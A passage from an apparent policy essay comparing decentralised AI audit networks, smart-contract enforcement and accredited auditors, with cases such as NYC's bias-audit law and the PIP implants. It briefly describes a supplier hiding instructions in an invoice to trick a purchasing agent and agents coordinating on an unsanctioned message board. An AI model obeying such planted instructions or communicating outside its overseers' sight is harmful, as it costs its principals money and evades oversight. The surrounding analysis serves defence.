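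The protection weakens if auditors collude. Suppose five auditors vote on every step, and a rival company secretly controls a random 10% of the seats. The chance that it sees any given step is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If it controls 30%, the share of malicious participants that TRUST is supposed to withstand, the chance rises to 83%. The network mixes traces from different companies, so the rival would have to work out which fragments belong together, but repeated details about the same applicant could make that easy. Larger panels would give the rival more chances to see each step.

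Splitting a trace also makes it harder for honest auditors to catch errors that span several segments, as Huang and colleagues admit. Suppose a trace has 20 steps, each auditor sees four chosen at random, and an error is visible only when two particular steps are compared. An auditor who checks one of those steps has a 3 in 19 chance of also seeing the other. Under TRUST's voting rule, blocking a step takes two of the five auditors who check it, and the chance that at least two of them see both steps is only about 18%. If the network protects the trace more strictly by showing each auditor only one step, no auditor can find the error.

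The Hugging Face investigation would have been especially hard to divide in this way. An auditor with only one agent's log might have seen a strange message without learning that about 1,200 agents were using the same board. Huang and colleagues' separate method for teams of agents maps how the agents interacted and traces a failure to its source. It found the right source 70% of the time, compared with 54–63% for standard methods. But someone has to see the whole record to draw the map. Interviews with staff are even harder to divide, because a good follow-up question depends on the previous answer.

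### Vetted members, secure rooms and hidden data

A network could instead admit only auditors whose identity, skills and conflicts of interest it has checked. This gives up anonymity and open entry, and lets whoever runs the checks exclude people. The company being audited would probably also want a say in who audits it, as OpenAI has over Transluce's staff. If it could reject any auditor, it could remove the strictest ones. A reasonable compromise would be for the network to vet 200 auditors, draw five at random, and let the company object to one or two for stated reasons. This would keep one of the main attractions of a decentralised network, which is that the company has little control over who audits it.

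Secure rooms protect the evidence by having auditors read it on computers at the company or another guarded site and take away only notes that someone has cleared. This suits weights and internal messages, but few people can take part at a time, and those who live far away may not be able to take part at all. Other members of the network cannot repeat the work, so their votes on the verdict depend mostly on whether they believe the auditors who visited. A company that supplies the computers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, could in principle see which files the auditors open.

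With zero-knowledge proofs or protected hardware, a network can stay open to anonymous members because they can check results without seeing the underlying data. But these members can only get answers to questions they think to ask. Nobody would have asked how many agents used an unsanctioned message board before knowing the board existed. Investigators who can browse the records may come across such things by accident.

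These methods could work together. Anonymous members could test the model with queries and check proofs, while a small vetted team reads the internal records. Before the company redacts anything, the team could publish a salted hash of its full report. If a court or a parliamentary committee later obtained a copy, it could check that nobody had changed the report since. The team could also publish a list of what it asked to see and what the company refused. A witnessed log would be enough for publishing both the hash and the list.

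## What follows a failed audit: smart contracts, enforcement and liability

Auditors with enough access may conclude that the hiring model fails, but their report protects people only if someone acts on it. Supporters of decentralised networks want smart contracts to impose consequences automatically, so that a vendor can't delay them or negotiate them away. But a contract can act only on the money, records and permissions it already controls on its own blockchain.

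### Escrow, bonds and credentials

When a smart contract receives a "fail" verdict, it can refund a payment held in escrow or take a bond the vendor deposited. It can also revoke a credential and refuse any transaction that requires one.

In *ERC-8004*, a forum thread about a standard for AI agents, a developer describes AgentChain, which uses both escrow and bonds. A client puts the fee for a computing task in escrow, and the worker posts a bond and then submits a result. Anyone can dispute the result during a challenge window. AgentChain then narrows the dispute to a single step, which takes 11 rounds for a task of four billion steps, and the loser's bond goes to the winner. This works because a computer can settle the dispute and the contract already holds the money.

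Credentials suit AI agents that spend money. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a wallet holding $50,000. The wallet is a smart contract that pays an invoice only if the agent's credential is valid and the day's spending stays within $5,000. Auditors discover that a supplier can trick the agent by hiding instructions in an invoice, so the network revokes the credential and the wallet blocks the next payment. Ethereum's *ERC-8196*, a proposed standard, describes similar wallets, which carry out an agent's transaction only with cryptographic proof that the transaction complies with the owner's policy.

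The wallet has to check the credential at every payment. *How Do You Prove an AI Agent Was Authorized to Act?*, a post by a company that sells such checks, gives the example of an agent that receives a 90-day access key for a project that ends on day 3. Unless somebody cancels the key, it works for another 87 days.

Revocation can't recover money that the agent has already spent. If a supplier tricked the agent into spending its full allowance for two days, the company has lost $10,000. The agent can still delete files, send emails or use a company credit card. And if the company dislikes the verdict, it can move its money to a wallet that doesn't check credentials. The arrangement therefore protects a company from its agent much more than it protects other people from the company. Suppliers could help by accepting payments only from agents with valid credentials.

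### A hiring model on private servers

Suppose an employer puts its $100,000 annual fee for the hiring model into a smart contract, and the vendor adds a $500,000 bond. Auditors find that the model shortlists 30% of men but only 20% of equally qualified women. Within minutes of the verdict, the contract refunds the fee, takes the bond and lists the hash of the model's weights as failed.

Meanwhile, the model keeps running, because the contract can't switch off the vendor's servers or delete copies of the weights that employers have installed on theirs. It can't make the vendor hand over emails showing when its engineers learned of the problem. It also can't compensate the rejected women, since it has no record of who they are. Someone with access to the employer's files would have to find them and assess their claims.

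Customers can help enforce an audit's verdict. Before sending an application, an employer's software could require a signed statement from the vendor's hardware that it is running an approved model. This is safer than blocking the failed model, because the vendor could change one weight to get a new hash that isn't on the blocklist. But it only affects employers who choose to check. If a vendor and its customers are happy to continue, stopping them takes a court order or a regulator with legal powers. Some US politicians want more of these powers for AI. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response to hacks by rogue agents.

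### ERC-8004 and its registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains where a wallet or marketplace could look up an agent's record. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and points to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry collects feedback from clients. The Validation Registry records independent checks, such as a rerun of the agent's work or a hardware attestation.

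An audit network could post its verdicts in ERC-8004's Validation Registry, because the standard lets a validator be a single trusted party, a committee or a group with money at stake. But the standard leaves slashing and payment to other systems, so a failed check has no effect unless somebody builds a contract that acts on it.

The Identity and Reputation Registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 agents registered by 13 May on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Only roughly 12,000 of them had a valid file that listed at least one service (3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* classed about 95% of the 34,019 agents it analysed as inactive.

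The Validation Registry, which matters most for audits, had not launched on any of the three main networks by then. That left client feedback, which Xiong and colleagues found easy to fake. The Reputation Registry prevents an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from a second account. Reviewers don't have to put down a deposit or show that they have used the agent. The median cost of posting a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

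Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as apparently coordinated fake accounts. Without feedback from these accounts, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

A single hostile review can also ruin a good record, because the registry averages scores without limiting their range. The most-reviewed agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 reviews, and one review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. If a wallet revoked credentials whenever the average fell below 50, a rival could cut off this agent for a few cents. The specification warns against unfiltered averages and requires users to choose whose reviews to count, but Xiong and colleagues point out that the system it envisages for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet.

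ERC-8004 is still a draft. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Web 4.0* that only two of 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI agents had reached final status, although developers often use drafts in live products.

### The proof-of-control standard

Feedback and verdicts are only as reliable as the evidence about what an agent did. The Advanced AI Society, Tricia Wang's group, released version 0.1 of its Proof-of-Control standard on 23 September 2026. LF Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026) describes it as a standard for tamper-evident evidence that an agent stayed within the controls it was given. The evidence has to identify a known operator and cover six domains: provenance, privacy, portability, authorization, identity and security. Outsiders should be able to check it without needing special access or relying on the operator's word.

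*How Do You Prove an AI Agent Was Authorized to Act?*, which predates version 0.1, describes three grades of evidence in the society's approach. From weakest to strongest, they are evidence that the operator verifies itself, evidence that others can verify independently, and cryptographic proof.

None of these aims requires a blockchain, since a signed record in a witnessed log would also be tamper-evident and outsiders could check it. LF Decentralized Trust's announcement doesn't mention a blockchain, but Roberts reports that Wang expects verification to rely partly on distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs.

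LF Decentralized Trust is the Linux Foundation's division for blockchains and related technology. The foundation, a large host of open-source projects, houses the standard there as a community lab, a category for early-stage work, so its backing doesn't show that the standard works. The society joined LF Decentralized Trust as an associate member in April, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Decentralized Trust Announces 10 New Members* (2026).

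The standard also has competition from the same foundation. The Linux Foundation has taken on TRACE, a specification for evidence from protected hardware, with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. It also hosts the Agent Name Service, which builds on the internet's existing domain names and certificates. The foundation presents this service as a way to verify agents' identities.

An auditor has to judge whether an agent's controls are any good, as well as whether the agent obeyed them. If the purchasing agent's only rule is to spend no more than $5,000 a day, it can pay a fraudulent invoice for $4,000 and still comply.

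### Wrong verdicts, bugs and upgrade keys

A smart contract carries out a wrong verdict as quickly as a right one. Xia and colleagues cite Moonwell, a lending service on a blockchain, where a misconfigured oracle led to a loss of $1.78 million. An audit network's mistakes could spread further. If hundreds of companies use purchasing agents built on the same model, one wrong verdict on that model could stop all their payments at once.

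The contract itself may also have a bug. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a piece of shared code that hundreds of wallets from the company Parity relied on. This froze about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million. No one could release the money, even though the owners could prove it was theirs.

To avoid such disasters, many projects keep upgrade keys, which let their holders replace a contract's code. Hackers target these keys. In October 2024, they gained control of three of the 11 keys to Radiant Capital, a lending service, which was enough to change its contracts and take about $50 million. The holders of an audit network's keys could likewise cancel a "fail" verdict or redirect a bond, whatever the auditors decided. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Before relying on a network, an employer should find out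 who holds the keys, how many of them it takes to change the code, and how much warning users get.

Enforcement can also harm bystanders. Lit Protocol, a company that sells technology for controlling blockchain transactions, describes a case from May 2026 in which a court ordered Circle, the issuer of the digital dollar USDC, to freeze a contract that pooled many people's deposits. The freeze locked up about $12.6 million, including the money of people with no connection to the dispute. The court reversed the order days later as unwarranted, and the depositors could get their money back because Circle had the power to unfreeze it. If the contract had automatically paid the money to an anonymous account, a second court order might not have recovered it.

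### Appeals or immediate execution

An appeal gives a wrongly failed vendor a chance to correct the verdict before the penalty takes effect, but it also gives a dishonest one time to continue. Let *p* be the chance that a "fail" verdict is right, *H* the daily harm from leaving a bad system running, and *C* the daily cost of stopping a good one. Suspending the system during the appeal does less damage on average if

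*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If 95% of "fail" verdicts are right, immediate suspension is worthwhile even when *H* is only about a nineteenth of *C*. But under TRUST's own assumptions, its panel of five experts would be wrong about 72% of the steps it rejects. If whole verdicts were equally unreliable, *H* would have to be at least 2.6 times *C* to justify immediate suspension.

Slow procedures can also cause losses. In September 2021, a faulty update to Compound, another lending service, began giving tokens to users who weren't entitled to them, putting about $80 million worth at risk. The developers quickly understood the problem, but any change to the code required a vote and a waiting period that together took seven days. This rule protects users from sudden harmful changes, but here it delayed the repair.

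A sensible compromise is to apply reversible measures at once and delay the irreversible ones. The network could suspend the purchasing agent's credential immediately and restore it if the appeal succeeds, while the contract keeps the vendor's bond locked until the appeal is over. The hiring model's bond would have to stay locked for years, because evidence of discrimination may take that long to emerge. At 5% interest, locking up $500,000 for three years costs the vendor about $75,000.

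Appeals also bring back some of the human discretion that smart contracts were meant to remove, because whoever decides them has the final say.

### Whom an injured person can sue

A woman whom the hiring model wrongly rejected would probably first seek redress from the employer and the vendor. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

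She might also want to sue the auditors, for example if the vendor is bankrupt or bribed them. This is difficult even when the auditor is a well-known firm, because courts often limit how far auditors are liable to people who weren't their clients. With a decentralised network, she also has to work out who the auditors are and whether she can sue the network itself.

Many such networks are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which token holders make decisions by voting through smart contracts. US courts have been unwilling to treat a DAO as software that nobody is responsible for. The leading case concerns Ooki DAO, which took over a crypto trading service from its founders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders transferred the service to put it beyond enforcement. In December 2022, a federal court in California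 ruled that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. The court also accepted that posting the legal papers in the help chat on the DAO's website and in its online forum was proper notice.

In June 2023, a court ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website after nobody appeared to defend it. The judgment was against the organisation, so it didn't settle whether individual token holders had to pay. The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as the token holders who voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage people from taking part in governance. In an audit network, the same definition would cover the auditors.

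Two private lawsuits went further. In March 2023, another federal court in California let users of the same trading service pursue a negligence claim after a hacker stole about $55 million. The court found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that investors holding its tokens were partners. In November 2024, a court reached a similar conclusion about Lido DAO, which runs a cryptocurrency staking service. The court let a plaintiff who had lost money on Lido's token proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because he had plausibly alleged that they helped run the DAO. It dismissed a fourth investor because the allegations against it were insufficient.

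Both partnership rulings came at an early stage, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and neither concerned an audit. But they would worry any auditor with assets to lose, because a partner can be liable for all of a partnership's debts. If a court awarded injured applicants $2 million and the network had $500,000, an auditor who owned 1% of the tokens might have to pay the remaining $1.5 million and then try to recover the other holders' shares from them, though most would be anonymous. Qualified professionals who use their real names would bear most of this risk, so the best auditors might stay away.

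Soon after the Lido ruling, a US appeals court held that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on certain smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. The court reasoned that nobody could own or control these contracts because nobody could change them. An injured person might therefore be able to sue token holders for damages even though nobody could carry out an order to correct the contract.

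### DAOs with legal personality

Some legislatures have created legal forms for DAOs. Wyoming has let them register as limited liability companies since 2021, and Utah and the Marshall Islands have their own DAO laws. Since July 2024, Wyoming has also let a DAO with at least 100 members become a decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. Token holders of Uniswap, a large crypto exchange, voted to adopt this form in 2025.

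This helps auditors more than it helps the people they injure. The applicants in the example above could sue the network, but they could collect only its $500,000 instead of the full $2 million. They could still sue an auditor who personally took a bribe, if they could identify him. A legislature could reduce the shortfall by requiring the network to carry insurance as a condition of its members' protection. The proof-of-control standard would help in claims about agents because it requires a known operator, which gives the injured person a name to start with.

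### Bonds and insurance pools

Proponents reply that people would rarely need courts if bonds and insurance pools paid them automatically. De Rossi and colleagues expect insurance pools to develop around ERC-8004's records. Many vendors or investors deposit money in such a pool, and a smart contract pays claims from the pool after a verdict.

The reply is right that smart contracts are faster than courts. The Ooki case took almost nine months although nobody defended it. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and more than two years later the court was still deciding who could join the case. A smart contract can pay within minutes. Fast payment works well for the purchasing agent, because the company knows how much it lost and has a wallet to receive the money. A $50,000 bond would cover everything the agent could spend.

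It works much less well for the hiring model. Suppose each of 500 employers uses the model on 1,000 women. If it shortlists 200 of them instead of 300, 100 women at each employer miss out. If a fifth of those would have got the job, and each lost $15,000 in pay before finding another, the losses come to $300,000 per employer, or $150 million altogether. The vendor's $500,000 bond would pay $50 to each of the 10,000 women who lost out on a job.

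Pooling lets vendors share the cost but doesn't remove it. If each vendor has a 2% chance per year of causing a $150 million loss, its average annual loss is $3 million, and it must pay at least that much into the pool each year. The pool also needs large reserves, because many vendors may fail together. If 30 of them build on the same flawed model, the losses could reach $4.5 billion in one year. Conventional insurers face the same problem, but they can spread their risks across other lines of business and buy insurance of their own.

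A pool that holds the audit network's own tokens is even weaker. News that the network passed a harmful model would lower the price of those tokens just as the claims arrived. If the pool's investors also vote on whether to pay claims, they have a reason to reject them.

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, so injured people would not have to prove carelessness. It recommends larger punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophic risks. These remedies depend on legislatures and courts. A bond could still provide a quick first payment, as long as the contract's terms don't make people give up their right to sue for the rest.

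## Accredited audit firms as the alternative

People harmed by a bad audit can at least find the firm responsible if it is accredited. An accredited firm has an address, named staff and usually insurance, and an outside body has checked that it is fit to do the work. Companies have long relied on such firms to check food safety and medical devices. Since 2025, international rules have also covered firms that certify how companies manage AI.

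### The chain from standard to certificate

Suppose the hiring vendor wants a certificate showing that it manages its AI responsibly. Several organisations have to do their part before the certificate means anything:

1. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, write the standard. They published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which means the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI.
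2. The same organisations write rules for the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, as IEC (2025) explains. The general standard already forbids certifiers to sell consulting on such systems.
3. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks that a firm follows these rules. Its assessors review the firm's files and watch its auditors at work.
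4. The accredited firm audits the vendor. It reads the vendor's policies, then interviews staff and samples records to find out whether people follow them. The vendor has to correct serious failings before the firm will certify it.
5. The firm issues a certificate that states which parts of the business it covers. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

Accreditation establishes who decides that an auditor is competent, which open networks struggle to do. But assessors watch only a few of a firm's audits, and AI is new to most certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition of the rules for AI certifiers, calls AI certification "a new certification market". Firms can also sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should check for it.

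### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate covers how the vendor manages its AI. According to *AI management standard*, a summary by the Estonian standards body EVS, ISO/IEC 42001 covers matters such as leadership, planning, staff competence, risk assessment, monitoring and corrective action. An auditor would check that the vendor assesses the risk of discrimination, puts somebody in charge of it and acts on what it finds. The auditor does not have to test the model, and the standard sets no maximum gap in shortlist rates between groups.

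The vendor could therefore keep its certificate with a model that shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. The vendor might test every release, find the gap, record a reason for accepting it and have a manager sign the decision. The auditor could object to the reasoning, but not to the gap itself.

The vendor could also replace the model a week after the auditor leaves. A published hash would not match the new model, but a management-system certificate stays valid however many times the model changes, as long as staff follow the procedures. The accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic announced in January 2025 is evidence of how the company runs its AI work, not a finding that any particular Claude model is safe.

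Such evidence is still useful because a management audit can check whether anyone at the vendor reads complaints, which a contest or a panel that only queries the hiring model cannot do. The audit also leaves records that investigators can use later. No law requires the certificate, according to DataGuard's *ISO 42001*, a guide for companies that want one.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

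The EU AI Act goes further for some systems by requiring an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess regulated products. Under Article 31, a notified body must have legal personality under the law of a member state and be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't help to develop or sell such systems, or advise their developers. It needs permanent access to staff who understand the relevant kind of AI and data, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability itself.

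An anonymous network could not meet all these conditions. It could set up and insure a company in an EU state, but nobody could confirm that its voters were independent of the developer or its competitors without knowing who they were. A network with vetted members might qualify, but it would then be close to an ordinary firm that hires outside experts.

When a notified body assesses an AI system that isn't part of a product, it examines the developer's management and the system's technical documentation. It can use the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. It can demand the model's weights (white-box access) only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient.

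The hiring model does not need a notified body. For most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the developer assesses its own system. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the developer can do this only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual assessment, which often involves a notified body.

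The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission lists the designated bodies in a public database called NANDO. The duties on developers start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators postponed these duties partly so that companies would have the necessary standards in time. Further delays to the standards would increase demand for notified bodies, because developers of biometric systems could not assess their own systems without the standards.

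### The PIP breast implants

Notified bodies have assessed medical devices for decades, and their worst known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system.

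TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a certifier must act if it has evidence of a problem, but has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine business records or test devices. National law decides whether patients can claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

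The French cases went differently. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to more than 1,600 women. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

The women had a known defendant able to pay, which victims of an anonymous network would lack. But the litigation took more than a decade, and its outcome depended on the country.

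A blockchain would not have helped much, because PIP's purchase records existed and the certifier didn't read them. An unannounced visit or a laboratory test of a few implants would have been far more useful. EU law now requires certifiers of higher-risk medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An auditor of the hiring model could similarly test the version employers are using, without telling the vendor when.

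### When the client picks and pays the auditor

PIP hired the firm that examined it, TÜV Rheinland. Most certifiers and most auditors of company accounts are also hired by the companies they examine. A strict auditor risks losing the client to a lenient one, and the client can shop around before anyone has written a report.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports.

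Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose about half for the new system. The other half kept the old one. The new system changed four things over two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
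- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, from a central pool. Plants under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

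Under the old system, auditors were inventing results. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for these particles fell just under the limit, but few of the repeat measurements did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

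The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where they had random assignment and re-checks. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. They had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial.

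Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Honest reporting jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but this timing is weaker evidence than a separate randomised trial. The reforms also didn't eliminate false reports. Funds raised for the study paid the auditors, so the trial doesn't show who would fund a permanent scheme.

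### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI audits

A decentralised network could copy all four reforms. TRUST already draws its auditors at random, but it pays them largely for agreeing with each other, whereas Duflo and colleagues paid auditors for agreeing with a separate measurement. In Gujarat, paying for consensus would have rewarded the common practice of reporting a figure just under the limit.

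Re-checks would work well for the hiring model's shortlist rates, because a second auditor can recalculate them from the same files. If every audit had a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsified five reports in a year would have a 67% chance of facing at least one. Re-checks would work much less well for questions of judgement, such as whether a gap in those rates is acceptable, because honest auditors can disagree and a second opinion would not show that the first was wrong.

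A regulator could impose the same reforms without a blockchain. It could pool fees charged to each vendor, draw an auditor at random from a list of accredited firms, and send another firm to repeat some of the work. A blockchain could let everyone verify the draw, but so would a published list of firms combined with a public random number.

Someone also has to be able to force vendors to take part. A network can assign auditors at random, but a vendor who dislikes the auditor it draws can go elsewhere, which the Gujarat plants could not do.

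### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City has tried compulsory audits of hiring software but lets employers choose the auditor. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The penalty for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day.

The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the hiring model, women's ratio is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the 0.67 and keep using the model, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

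Few employers published anything at first. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or carry more weight than any other factor. Two employers can use the same software and disagree about whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

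Employers also have a financial reason to avoid audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law for a year costs at most $547,500 (365 × $1,500), if the city counts one violation a day. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

The audits that employers did publish were often poor. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) collected 116 of them from 44 reports. Some used "test data" instead of data from real applicants, including scores that an auditor had produced with a random number generator. Random scores are almost certain to look fair and reveal nothing about the tool. Employers can also legally rely on an audit that uses data from other employers' applicants, so the audit they publish may contain little or none of their own data.

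In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Leaving these applicants out can substantially change the impact ratio. Suppose a hiring model selected 300 of 1,000 men and 290 of 1,000 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.97. Another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the model rejected them all, it selected 290 of 1,500 women, and the ratio falls to 0.64. If the model selected all 500, the ratio rises to 1.76.

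Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

The results also give some reason to worry that auditors favour their clients. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The absence of published failures could reflect lenient auditing, but employers may also have chosen not to publish audits that their tools failed.

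Some employers and auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, erasing the earlier result. A tamper-evident public record would solve this problem. Gerchick and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, in which the enforcement agency would keep a central collection of audits. A decentralised network would have done little about the law's other weaknesses, since its auditors would have received the same incomplete data from the same employers.

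### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

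Complaints did not fill the gap. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt mention that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer she was reporting. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found.

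Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues traced a fifth of the reports they collected to DCI. Whenever they noticed identical results in more than one place, the results came from DCI's audits. Employers can legally pool their data, though, which may explain many of these cases.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff under a new commissioner, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. By contrast, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law that will require employers to tell applicants about such tools from October 2027 but does not require bias audits. Courts there may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination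 cases.

### Names, secrets and licences

Audit firms have advantages over anonymous networks. A customer can look up who led an audit and what that person knows about hiring. An anonymous auditor can escape a bad record by opening a new account, which is harder for an accountant, who would need a new name and qualifications.

Firms can also handle secrets better. The vendor that hires one can show its training records to three named people under contract, and if one of them leaks the files, the firm can dismiss that person and the vendor can sue. Unlike TRUST, the firm doesn't have to split the evidence into fragments.

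A firm's accreditation works like a large deposit, because a firm that loses it also loses its future profits from AI audits. At 5% interest, a profit of $2 million a year would be worth about $40 million. That is more than four times the $9 million deposit that would deter a network auditor from taking a $1 million bribe at a 10% chance of detection, and the firm doesn't have to lock up any money.

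The threat has to be believable, though. In 2002 Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave up its licence to audit listed US companies after a criminal conviction connected with Enron. The firm collapsed, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. With only four giant firms left, a regulator would hesitate to close another. EY survived the Wirecard fraud, after which Germany's audit regulator fined its German firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities.

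The partner who manages a large client may also see the risk differently from the rest of the firm, because keeping the client raises her own income while all the partners share the losses if the firm is caught. A network that gives the decision to five randomly chosen auditors reduces this danger, and so would requiring a second, unconnected firm to review the verdict.

### Cost and speed

Price comparisons are rough because firms and networks rarely do the same job. On Huang and colleagues' figures for TRUST, having experts check the reasoning for all 2,000 applicants would cost $40,000 to $400,000. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which would cost $140,000 at an assumed $5,000 per person-week. That work included interviews and an examination of internal records, whereas the TRUST figure covers votes on written reasoning.

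Decentralised networks are faster than audit firms at narrow questions. A token vote on Polymarket takes days, whereas METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic. But a firm spends much of its time gaining access and talking to staff, which a vote does not replace. An annual audit is still far too infrequent for a vendor that updates its model every month, since eleven of the twelve versions would go unexamined. Automated tests could cover those versions, and a firm could run them as easily as a network could.

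The low fees that make networks look cheap may also lead to incomplete audits. Huang and colleagues budget $1 to $10 for an expert's check that takes from minutes to hours. At $10 for half an hour, a specialist in employment discrimination would earn $20 an hour, much less than a firm would pay. In Gujarat, the average plant paid 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors made up the difference by skipping some measurements.

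## Inspection by regulators as the alternative

A private firm, however well paid, can audit a company only with the company's permission, and the company can end the audit by cancelling the contract. A public inspectorate doesn't need permission, and the law can allow its staff to enter a building, copy files, question employees under oath, take a product off the market and fine the company.

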